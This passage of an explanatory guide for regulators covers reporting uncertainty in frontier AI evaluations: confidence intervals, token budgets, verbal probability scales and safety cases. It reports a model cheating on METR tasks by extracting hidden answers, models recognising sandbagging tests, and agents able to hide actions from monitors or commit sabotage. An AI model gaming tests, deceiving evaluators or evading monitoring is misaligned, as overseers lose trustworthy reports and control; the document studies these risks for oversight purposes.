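OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives 2 of 10, and AISI later gave 3 of 10. The figures may come from different versions of the model or different sets of runs. Chance alone could also explain the differences, since 1 success in 10 attempts has a 95% interval of about 2% to 40%. An official who compared the 1 in 10 with Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 might conclude that GPT-5.5 was a much weaker attacker, but ten attempts per model are too few to establish that.

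The formula used to calculate the range also matters. The card gives GPT-5.5's score on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, meaning the share it solved at least once in five attempts, as "90.5% ± 12.9%". That range runs from about 78% to an impossible 103%. The numbers are consistent with the model solving 19 of 21 tasks and with a simple formula that works badly near 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval for 19 out of 21 is about 71% to 97%, so the simple formula put the lower end too high.

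An author should also say what kind of range is shown. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report uses standard error bars, which are about half as wide as 95% intervals. A reader who mistook them for 95% intervals would think the results were about twice as precise as they are.

### One model, three time horizons

A confidence interval can also depend on a decision the evaluator made before calculating it. In June, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the model would complete half the time.

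Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden scoring tests. METR had to decide how to count these attempts, and each choice produced a very different estimate.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
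|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. The upper end of that interval equals more than five years of full-time work.

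METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest was well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results, and the other two depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different figure.

Someone who saw only "11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40)" would think METR had nearly ruled out anything above 40 hours, but both other estimates are above 40 hours. The interval was correct for the chosen scoring method but didn't include uncertainty about the method itself. When a reasonable change of method moves the estimate outside the original interval, the author should report both results.

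AISI made a similar check on its estimate that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. When it left out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the trend.

Adding long tasks can narrow the interval around an estimate. When METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, it more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, and its estimates for recent models became more precise. AISI has only six such tasks in its hacking set, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can't calculate from them the point at which the model starts to fail. Adding long tasks also would not settle how METR should count a model that cheats on them.

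### Scores that were still rising

Weak elicitation usually makes a model look less capable than it is, and more trials do not correct the error. For example, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If an evaluator ran 100 attempts at the lower budget and saw five successes, the 95% interval would be about 2% to 11%. That estimate would be fairly precise for the lower budget but badly misleading about an attacker with a large budget.

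OpenAI cites AISI's finding that raising the budget in the corporate simulation from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. That figure is the largest gain, so an author should not present it as typical. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, which makes the score a lower bound on what the model could do.

The token budget can change a capability claim. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the corporate attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million could have run any number of attempts and still reported that no model could finish it. AISI also estimated that, 80% of the time, the best models could complete hacking tasks about 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours long with 50 million.

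For this reason, AISI recommends that evaluators report a curve showing performance at different budgets. If the curve flattens well before the limit, a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped, which strengthens a rule-out claim. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, for example, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Larger budgets seem to help most in areas such as hacking and coding, where a model can check its own work.

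An evaluator may still have good reasons to use a small budget. AISI limits some tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models, and it states the limit whenever it explains what a result means. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. It adds that this applies to its own test setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, and only to tasks similar to those in the test, so a reader can't easily mistake the estimate for the most the model can do.

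Cost also helps a regulator interpret a low success rate. Irregular, a security company, proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If each attempt cost $60 and one in ten succeeded, an attacker would spend $600 per success on average. That would be little to spend on breaking into a network worth millions, even though the model usually fails.

### Differences between the test and the harm

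A good confidence interval can describe a result that is only loosely related to the harm. In one AISI study, non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who used only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The whole interval is above 1, so the models almost certainly helped people with the writing.

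Even this result needs careful wording, because odds differ from probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% of the other group did, which is less than three times the internet group's rate.

The interval also doesn't measure whether those people could carry out the instructions. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access to models did not measurably increase the number of novices who finished. The two results are compatible, since writing a procedure and carrying it out are different tasks. A report that cited only one of them might exaggerate or understate the danger.

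Nobody can yet calculate a reliable margin of error for this kind of difference, so the author has to describe it in words, as AISI did for its undefended networks. The author can also say whether each known difference raises or lowers the result, and what further test would reduce the uncertainty.

### A model that recognises the test

Even a nearly perfect result can be hard to interpret, as Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows. In the test with the 52% rate of suspicion, the model had a reason to score below 50% but answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. In some samples, it explicitly called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval", according to OpenAI.

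GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly only because it suspected a test. Repeating the test wouldn't settle the question, because every repetition would contain the same clues that it was a test.

Based on the published numbers, even if all the wrong answers came from the 48% of samples without moderate or stronger signs of suspicion, the model would have answered about 99.2% of those samples correctly. So its good performance did not depend on the samples in which it openly suspected a test. The model may still have recognised the test without writing this down.

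That worry also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI reports that 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples across Apollo's wider set of tests showed moderate or stronger signs of suspicion, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. Forkast, a news site, reports later Apollo figures of 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The two GPT-5.5 figures differ so much that they probably come from different versions or tests, so an author should not put them on the same trend line. The fall from 43% to 16% could reflect either less suspicion of tests or fewer mentions of it in Sol's output.

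Apollo Research (2026) links this problem to the EU Code, which requires companies to include safety margins for uncertainties in their risk assessments. A company could meet that requirement more convincingly by stating how much of its margin covers evaluation awareness. Evaluators who report "We found no sandbagging" should at least give the share of samples in which the model seemed to know it was being tested.

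### Fixed words for probability

Some uncertainties are too complicated for a formula, so authors describe them with words such as "unlikely". Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have tried to standardize what these words mean.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for their analysts in a directive called ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive defines seven probability ranges and permits two terms for each, such as "likely" or "probable" for 55% to 80%. It strongly encourages analysts to use only one of the two sets of terms in a document.

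The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own scale. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), a study of how people interpret such terms, lists the IPCC ranges below.

| ICD 203 term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |
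| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | More likely than not | Over 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | Over 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | Over 90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | Over 99% |

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. An intelligence analyst would call a 15% risk "very unlikely", but 15% is too high for that term under the IPCC's guidance. An AI evaluator who borrows these words therefore has to name the scale. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so something "very likely" is also "likely". Wintle and colleagues note that readers may not realise this and may wonder whether "likely" stops at 90%.

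Both systems separate the probability of an event from confidence in the estimate, which depends on the quality of the reasoning and evidence behind it. The IPCC rates confidence from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how well it agrees.

Suppose one evaluator writes that a model is "unlikely" to complete an attack after it succeeded in only 50 of 500 attempts. Another writes the same after asking three experts. Both might mean a probability of 10%, but the first evaluator has much better grounds for the estimate. A regulator might accept the first estimate and ask for more tests after the second.

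ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers can confuse the two. For example, some readers would take "We have low confidence that the model is unlikely to succeed" to mean that the model will probably succeed, although the author meant only that the evidence was poor. Two sentences avoid the problem: "The model is unlikely to succeed. We have low confidence in this estimate because we tested only one kind of network."

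The directive also requires analysts to explain what causes the uncertainty, which assumptions the judgement depends on, and what new information would change it. If their judgement differs from an earlier one, they should state the change and explain how new information or different reasoning led to it.

### How readers interpret the words

A fixed scale works only if readers know it and use it. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from IPCC reports. Participants read eight sentences, two for each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". One sentence described heat waves as "very likely" to become more frequent. Participants gave the probability they thought the authors had in mind.

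Half of the experiment used a link to a table of official meanings, and the other half printed the numerical range in brackets after each term. With the link, only 27% of participants' answers on average were consistent with the official meaning. Participants opened the table at about one in eight opportunities. With the ranges in the text, consistency rose to 40%, so most answers were still wrong by the IPCC's standard. Budescu and colleagues thought people's existing beliefs, including their politics, were one reason.

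Wintle and colleagues repeated and extended this experiment with 924 people, using the ICD 203 scale and sentences from US intelligence reports. They randomly assigned participants to one of four formats: ranges in brackets, a link to a table, a small box that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the term, or no explanation. Participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the author meant.

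The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone thought "very unlikely" meant 1% to 15%, and the official range was 5% to 20%, the overlap would be 10 percentage points out of a combined 19, or about 53%. The average overlap was 66% with brackets and 32% without any explanation. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. The two experiments measured consistency differently, so the 66% is not evidence that the intelligence scale is easier to understand than the climate one.

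Neither experiment tested regulators, who may read more carefully. The volunteers in the second were members of the public, just over half of them from Australia. But training may not solve the problem. Wintle and colleagues cite earlier research in which weather forecasters, who learn to match particular words to numbers, still interpreted the words differently when the context changed.

A Model Report or system card that uses the term "very unlikely" should include the range each time, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", because many readers will not look at a glossary.

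### How AI reports word risk

The most important risk judgements about AI often lack probability ranges. METR agreed with Anthropic that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe. METR's summary of its review doesn't attach a probability to that phrase, and neither the ICD 203 scale nor the IPCC scale includes it.

In ICD 203, "very unlikely" means a 5% to 20% chance. Few people would call a chance of catastrophe that large "very low", so the author presumably means something much smaller. But one reader might think of 1 in 100 and another of 1 in 100,000, and both could agree with the sentence. "Not negligible" rules out very little, because people disagree about how small a catastrophic risk must be before they can ignore it. Neither phrase gives a time period, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 per month is about twelve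 times as large over a year.

Borrowing an existing scale wouldn't solve this, because the lowest range in ICD 203 starts at 1% and the IPCC's lowest term covers everything below that. For a catastrophe, the difference between 1 in 200 and 1 in 200,000 could determine whether a regulator allows a model onto the market. AI developers would need to add terms for such small probabilities or use numbers.

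Anthropic's change from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that the risk rose. Unless the company attaches a range to each term, a reader cannot tell whether it rose by half or became ten times as large. The change could reflect a more capable model, weaker safeguards or a more cautious author, and each would call for a different response. The rule that US intelligence analysts follow would require the author to explain the reason for the change.

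A verbal risk label remains undefined if the report's numbers measure something else. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described the model as a "low-risk incremental improvement" for the threats it was considering, and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. That range describes how long a task the model could complete, so a regulator would still have to ask what probability of harm METR counted as low.

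Hedging words such as "may" can also be ambiguous. AISI wrote that Mythos Preview's success in 3 of 10 attempts "indicates" an ability to attack weakly defended networks. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that GPT-5.5's success in 1 of 10 "may indicate" much the same ability. "May" could reflect the lower success rate, doubts about whether the result applies to real networks, or just a different writer. One complete attack is enough to show that GPT-5.5 can finish the simulation, so the author needed to express doubt only about whether the result applies to real networks.

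Consider a vague sentence of the kind that any developer might write: "The model may be capable of attacking small corporate networks." Using AISI's results for the newer version of Mythos Preview, an author could write:

> The model took over a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts (95% interval 31–83%), with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The network had no active defenders. We judge it very likely (80–95%) that the model could take over at least one in ten real networks with similarly weak security, if given access. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because we have not tested the model on real networks. We would lower the estimate if the model repeatedly failed on such networks.

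The 80–95% range is an illustration, not AISI's estimate. The new version is much longer, but it separates what happened from what the author believes. Later tests could also prove its claim wrong, while "may be capable" is nearly impossible to disprove.

### The case against numbers

Many organisations prefer words because they worry about false precision. A critic of the rewritten sentence could fairly ask where 80–95% came from. If the range is only an expert's impression, stating it in numbers may make it seem better supported than it is. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge this concern and quote a description of such numbers as an "illusion of rigor".

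METR's work on Sol partly supports the objection. "11.3 hours" looks exact to within a few minutes, although the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours and a different scoring method gives more than 270. Journalists and officials often repeat the first number they see and leave out the range. A number can also become a target in negotiations. If a company estimates a 0.9% risk and a regulator's limit is 1%, the two sides may argue over a tenth of a percentage point when neither has evidence that could distinguish 0.9% from 3%.

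Probabilities are harder to estimate for catastrophes that have never happened. An evaluator can count successful attacks in a simulation, but has no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Experts might give very different estimates and have no way to find out who was right.

These are good reasons to avoid exact numbers, but they do not make vague words safer. Readers of "very low" still imagine a probability, and the experiments suggest that it often differs from the one the author had in mind. Readers also can't see how large the uncertainty is or challenge it. Numerical ranges, unlike words such as "may", let organisations compare their past estimates with what happened and learn whether they tend to be too confident.

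An evaluator who has counted successes should always report the count, the number of attempts and an interval. For a judgement about real-world risk, a rounded range such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 over the next year" is usually more honest than a single figure, provided the evaluator explains that it is a judgement. If experts disagree by a factor of a thousand, the report should give their separate estimates, since an average would hide the disagreement.

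Sometimes the evidence can't support even a range. AISI found that without its token limit, the newest models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate their time horizons. It explained this and published only the figures measured with the limit, warning that they understated what the models could do. A regulator can act on that explanation by asking for harder tests, whereas an invented number might have led it to believe that the existing tests were good enough.

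## Build the argument from findings to acceptable risk

A regulator could receive a finding with a count, an interval and a confidence level and still not know whether the model is safe enough to release. Getting from "the model failed all 20 attempts" to "the risk is acceptable" takes several steps of reasoning. In a safety case, the author writes those steps down so that others can check them.

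### The parts of a safety case

The author starts with a top claim, such as "releasing this model poses an acceptable risk of cyberattacks", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. The author explains why the top claim follows from the narrower ones, and states any assumptions the case relies on without proof, such as that nobody outside the company can train the model further.

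A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case. It can concern a claim ("the model did succeed once"), the evidence ("the marking software was faulty") or the reasoning ("a model that fails this test might still manage the real attack").

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds two more parts: the objectives a system must meet to count as safe enough, and the scope within which the case holds. For example, a case that relied on the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 would not cover Mythos 5, the configuration that lacks some of those safeguards.

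Safety cases are much older than frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces their first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, and they are supposed to keep it up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

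### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards prevent it, or that the model will not attempt it. Capability findings have a different role in each argument.

In an inability argument, the findings are the main evidence. The developer shows that the model failed at something required to cause the harm. This argument suits weaker models and no longer holds once a model passes the tests.

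In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model may be dangerous and uses capability findings to decide how strong the safeguards must be. The safeguards must then be tested too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company asking teams of its strongest models to try to escape from the closed environments where it trains new ones. Better models make this a harder test, so a result from last year's models is weak evidence of whether the environments can contain this year's.

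The third argument concerns harm a model might cause on its own initiative. Apollo Research is assessing one version of this argument at OpenAI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward the model for working against its developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

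A very capable model could weaken all of that evidence by behaving well only when it suspects it is being tested. The developer must therefore also show that the model is not good enough at deception to fool the testers, which is another inability argument. As a result, a high capability score can weaken a case that seemed to rest on the model's intentions.

### A small inability case for hacking

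Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI published an early model for such arguments, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They start with risk models, which describe how an AI system could contribute to a cyberattack. They then derive proxy tasks from these, decide the conditions under which to test the system, and connect the results to the top claim. They point out that developers' tests already depend on an implicit argument of this kind.

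Suppose a developer wants to release a small model with no special safeguards against hacking. The developer's top claim is that the model will not enable anyone who could not already take over a corporate network to do so. The case below is invented, but it follows the template's steps.

| Supporting claim | Support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover every important way to use the model in an attack | Experts identified two: the model runs the attack alone, or it advises an unskilled person | A skilled attacker might need the model for only one difficult step |
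| The proxy tasks are easier than the real attack | The simulated network has known weaknesses and no defenders | The model might get stuck on something that real networks lack |
| The testers drew out the model's best performance | They used a helpful-only version, good tools and 100 million tokens per attempt | Performance was still rising at the limit |
| The model failed the proxy tasks | It never got past step 9 of 32 in 20 attempts, and unskilled testers who used it failed too | The marking software might have missed a success |

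If all four claims are true, the top claim is reasonable. Anyone who could use the model to take over a real network should have been able to use it on an easier one, and the testers would have noticed.

The coverage claim is the hardest to support with more testing. A model that fails a 32-step attack may still be excellent at one of the steps. If that step is finding an unknown flaw, a criminal group could use the model for it and do the other 31 steps itself. The developer could run the simulation a thousand times without discovering this risk, because the list of threats omits it.

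Doubt about the proxy task can be just as damaging. Mythos Preview failed AISI's industrial simulation without reaching the industrial part, so that failure, though real, would not support a developer's claim that "the model cannot attack industrial systems."

Elicitation is easier to check because the developer can raise the budget and see whether performance improves, as AISI did in its corporate attack test. If performance is still rising at the highest budget tested, the developer has to narrow the top claim to attackers with a limited budget and explain why those with larger budgets are not a concern.

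### How to combine the doubts

Suppose experts are certain that the model failed the tests, but give a 90% probability that the list of threats is complete, 90% that the proxy tasks are valid and 80% that elicitation was good enough. Each number sounds fairly reassuring. If the three claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648

There is therefore about a 35% chance that at least one part of the argument is wrong, so the developer should not describe the top claim as 90% certain based on this case. The 35% is not the chance that the model is dangerous, because the model might be harmless even if the argument is wrong.

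Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the claims are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the others. Often they aren't. A team that knows little about hacking might for that reason overlook a threat, choose a poor proxy task and write weak prompts. If the doubts overlap as much as possible, the probability that all three claims are true rises to 80%, the lowest of the three probabilities. If they overlap as little as possible, it falls to 60%, because the doubts of 10%, 10% and 20% add up to 40%. An author who doesn't know how the claims are related can say only that the probability is between 60% and 80%.

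A better method is to ask the experts how likely the proxy tasks are to be valid if the list of threats is complete, and how likely elicitation is to be good enough if the list is complete and the tasks are valid. The author can multiply these conditional probabilities without assuming independence, although they are still judgements.

Overlapping doubts helped the developer in this example because the case needed every claim to be true, but they weaken a case that presents two tests as backups for each other. If each test has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous capability and the tests are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If there is instead a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes both miss it, and each test still misses 10% of the time overall, the chance that both miss it rises to about 5.3%.

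This problem came up in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), which includes a table of defeaters for a worked safety case. One is that two inability claims rest on the same proxy-evaluation method, so they are not independently evaluated. The paper notes that many of its defeaters would be fatal to an argument based on inability alone, but matter less in its own case, which relies heavily on safeguards. Relying on safeguards helps only if they do not fail for the same reason as the tests. A model that is much more capable than its scores suggest might also be better than expected at getting past a monitor.

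Another defeater in the table concerns the top claim's target of 1 in 10,000. Nobody had derived that number or assessed how confident a reader should be in it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that such small numbers are fragile because the chance that the argument is wrong can be much larger than the calculated risk. Suppose a case concludes that the risk is 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that its reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 6 in 10,000, mostly because the reasoning might be flawed.

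### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes the longest public arguments of this kind. The first was a pilot in October 2025, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act against human intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic made the reports regular in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. That version also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

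The first one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, covers the whole company, including models that only its own staff can use. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. For each threat, the report describes how the harm could happen, which models matter most, what they can do, what safeguards exist and how high the risk is. The table summarises its conclusions.

| Threat | Main reasons for the rating | Rating |
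|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model with access to an organisation's systems | No consistent dangerous goals, in Anthropic's view; monitoring and security | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up science dangerously | Claude Opus 4.6 is far from fully automating the work, in Anthropic's view | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Classifiers, access controls and other safeguards for the more capable models | Very low but not negligible |
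| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Claude Opus 4.6 cannot yet give enough help, in Anthropic's view | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic relies on different arguments for different threats. It accepts that Opus 4.6 knows a lot about biology and chemistry, so the risk rating for known weapons depends heavily on safeguards. For novel weapons, the summary lists only continued monitoring of capabilities under current safeguards, so that rating depends mostly on the model's lack of capability. A regulator who learned of a much better way to elicit the model's abilities should therefore worry first about the ratings for novel weapons and automated research.

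The section on sabotage combines all three arguments. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 has no consistent dangerous goals, based on experience with earlier models and tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour. It then argues that the model could not have fooled those tests and has only a limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace. After describing the safeguards, Anthropic assesses eight ways the model could commit sabotage, such as hiding a back door in code or poisoning its successors' training data.

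Anthropic distinguishes between the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose and the risk if every developer behaved as it does. The two can differ greatly. If five companies sold equally dangerous models, each could truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little. A regulator responsible for the whole market needs both figures.

In its overall judgement, Anthropic weighs benefits as well as risks. It concludes that the risks are low and that its continued work therefore passes "a societal cost-benefit test", since the work keeps the company in a position to do useful things. A reader who accepts every risk rating could still reject that conclusion, because it also depends on how much good they believe Anthropic does.

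The report is no substitute for a Model Report either. The EU Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation and large-scale cyberattacks by people who misuse a model, but the report's four threats include neither. Anthropic acknowledges that the report does not cover every legal requirement and says it will use separate documents for the rest.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It is 186 pages long and has a coverage date of 15 July, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A regulator can use the coverage date to see which evidence the author had, and that anything from the following month may be missing. The post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* counts three threat models in the new report, treating chemical and biological weapons as one, while rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) still counts four.

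Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which, according to rud.is, retroactively weakened its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons. The gap is a good example of a defeater, because the February argument relied on those classifiers and no further test of the model's biology knowledge could have revealed the problem.

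rud.is writes that the rating for automated research "stays" at low, but in February it was "very low", so either it rose or the blog's account is loose. Anthropic's argument there had become weaker in any case, because its best task-based tests were saturated. In its review of the February report, METR had already said that this section did not adequately support its conclusion.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

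Anthropic's reports assess models that already exist, but in September 2026 OpenAI proposed working towards safety cases before frontier training begins. It had recent reason to do so. In August, it held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains. It paused training again in September after one of its agents got limited internet access.

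The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the 29 September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and not to use of the finished model. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

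A developer cannot test a model before training it, so an inability argument must rely on forecasts from earlier models and smaller runs. OpenAI therefore puts more weight on containment and monitoring. The headings listed in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also include a record of dissent, approval by senior leaders, a way to stop or reverse a run, and a check that the list of remaining risks is complete. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist would have to approve the run.

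thezvi thinks full implementation would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is the reliance on lists of risks, which is the coverage problem from the hacking example. He would also count an attempt at sabotage as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt supports the claim that the safeguards work but is strong evidence against the claim that the model will not try.

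OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two days earlier it had still been developing a framework for safety cases, so the resumed run probably did not have a complete safety case. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses from a review earlier that year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. A safety case that relied on monitoring would have needed to include the finding about hidden actions.

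By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. At the end of the month, it proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with proof that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

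### How British nuclear regulators use safety cases

Under OpenAI's proposal, the people who approve the case work for the company that wants to train the model. In the British nuclear industry, the operator writes the safety case and an independent regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), decides whether it is good enough. The operator must show that it has reduced the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting further safety measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

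ONR's inspectors cannot check every page, so they examine the parts that matter most and follow the reasoning down to the calculations and test records. They can withhold permission for important steps such as loading the first fuel. Operators have to review their safety cases whenever they change the plant, and also periodically, usually every ten years.

This kind of challenge can change a design. When British regulators assessed the EPR, the type of reactor now under construction at Hinkley Point C, they objected that its control and safety systems depended too much on each other. In 2009 they raised this concern in a joint statement with French and Finnish regulators. They had found a possible common cause of failure, much like the one two AI tests have when they share a proxy method. The designers added a backup safety system to the British version that would not fail for the same reason,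 because it does not use computers.

The EU AI Office has less control over timing, because a developer can release a model without the Office's approval. It also has less data to check the argument against. Nuclear inspectors have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, while a frontier model may be only a few months old and behave differently from its predecessor.

### The Nimrod Review

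Even in an experienced industry, people can write a safety case without examining whether the system is safe. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when fuel touched a very hot pipe. This danger had been part of the design for decades, and the aircraft's recent safety case should have identified it.

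The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the British government. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but its customer in the Ministry of Defence believed the work was complete. A company hired to give independent advice did not stop the process.

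Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but with shorter documents that people would use. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would start by looking for danger.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If a company has released six models without a catastrophe, its staff may assume that the seventh is also safe and look for evidence to support that conclusion. Experience with earlier models is evidence, and Anthropic uses it in its February report, but each large increase in capability weakens it. The Nimrod's record was also poor evidence, because a rare fire might not happen in 30 years of flying.

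### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself encourages this mistake. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and overlook evidence against it. She thinks engineers should instead look for ways the system could cause harm. She also criticises the lack of good evidence that safety cases work better than other kinds of regulation.

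Supporters have mostly accepted the danger of bias and changed how they build the argument. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein proposed that authors should gain confidence by finding and eliminating reasons for doubt. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) also asks authors to search for such reasons, called defeaters, and record how they dealt with them. The table in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* applies this approach to AI and includes doubts that remain unresolved. One is that using AI agents may change employees' behavior in unforeseeable ways, which the table lists as a doubt that neither more evidence nor a better argument would help resolve.

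Rushby has also pointed out that the alternatives depend on arguments too. A regulator who requires a list of tests must believe that a system which passes them is safe enough, but may never write down why.

These replies answer Leveson's objection only if someone searches hard for defeaters. A developer's own staff can list weak doubts, dismiss them all and miss a serious one. It helps to give the job to people who gain nothing from the release and have enough access to find problems. Leveson's objection about evidence is still strong, especially for AI, where safety cases are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent accidents.

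### What a regulator gains and loses

A regulator who receives only a list of scores has to guess why the developer thinks they are reassuring. With a safety case, the regulator can see which claims depend on which tests and how the conclusion would change if a test were faulty. When OpenAI retired its protein-binding test, for example, a complete case would have shown at once whether any conclusion relied on it. A case can also include evidence about safeguards and company practices, which capability scores don't measure.

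But scores are easier to compare than arguments. An official can put two models' results on the same test side by side, while two companies may organise their arguments so differently that nobody can tell which model is riskier. Checking an argument also takes more time and expertise. An agency with few technical staff may end up judging a 186-page document by the quality of its writing.

Whoever writes an argument also chooses what to include. A persuasive writer can leave out a low score that would be hard to miss in a complete list, or mention it after the reader has accepted the conclusion. The EU Code reduces this risk by requiring both a justification and all the relevant evaluation results. An official could read the results first and write down what they seem to support before reading the company's argument.

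## Word an outside evaluator's conclusion

An official who doesn't have time to check a developer's argument may want to rely on an outsider who has checked it. But "an independent organisation evaluated the model" can describe at least four different jobs, each supporting a different conclusion.

### Four jobs and what each one can show
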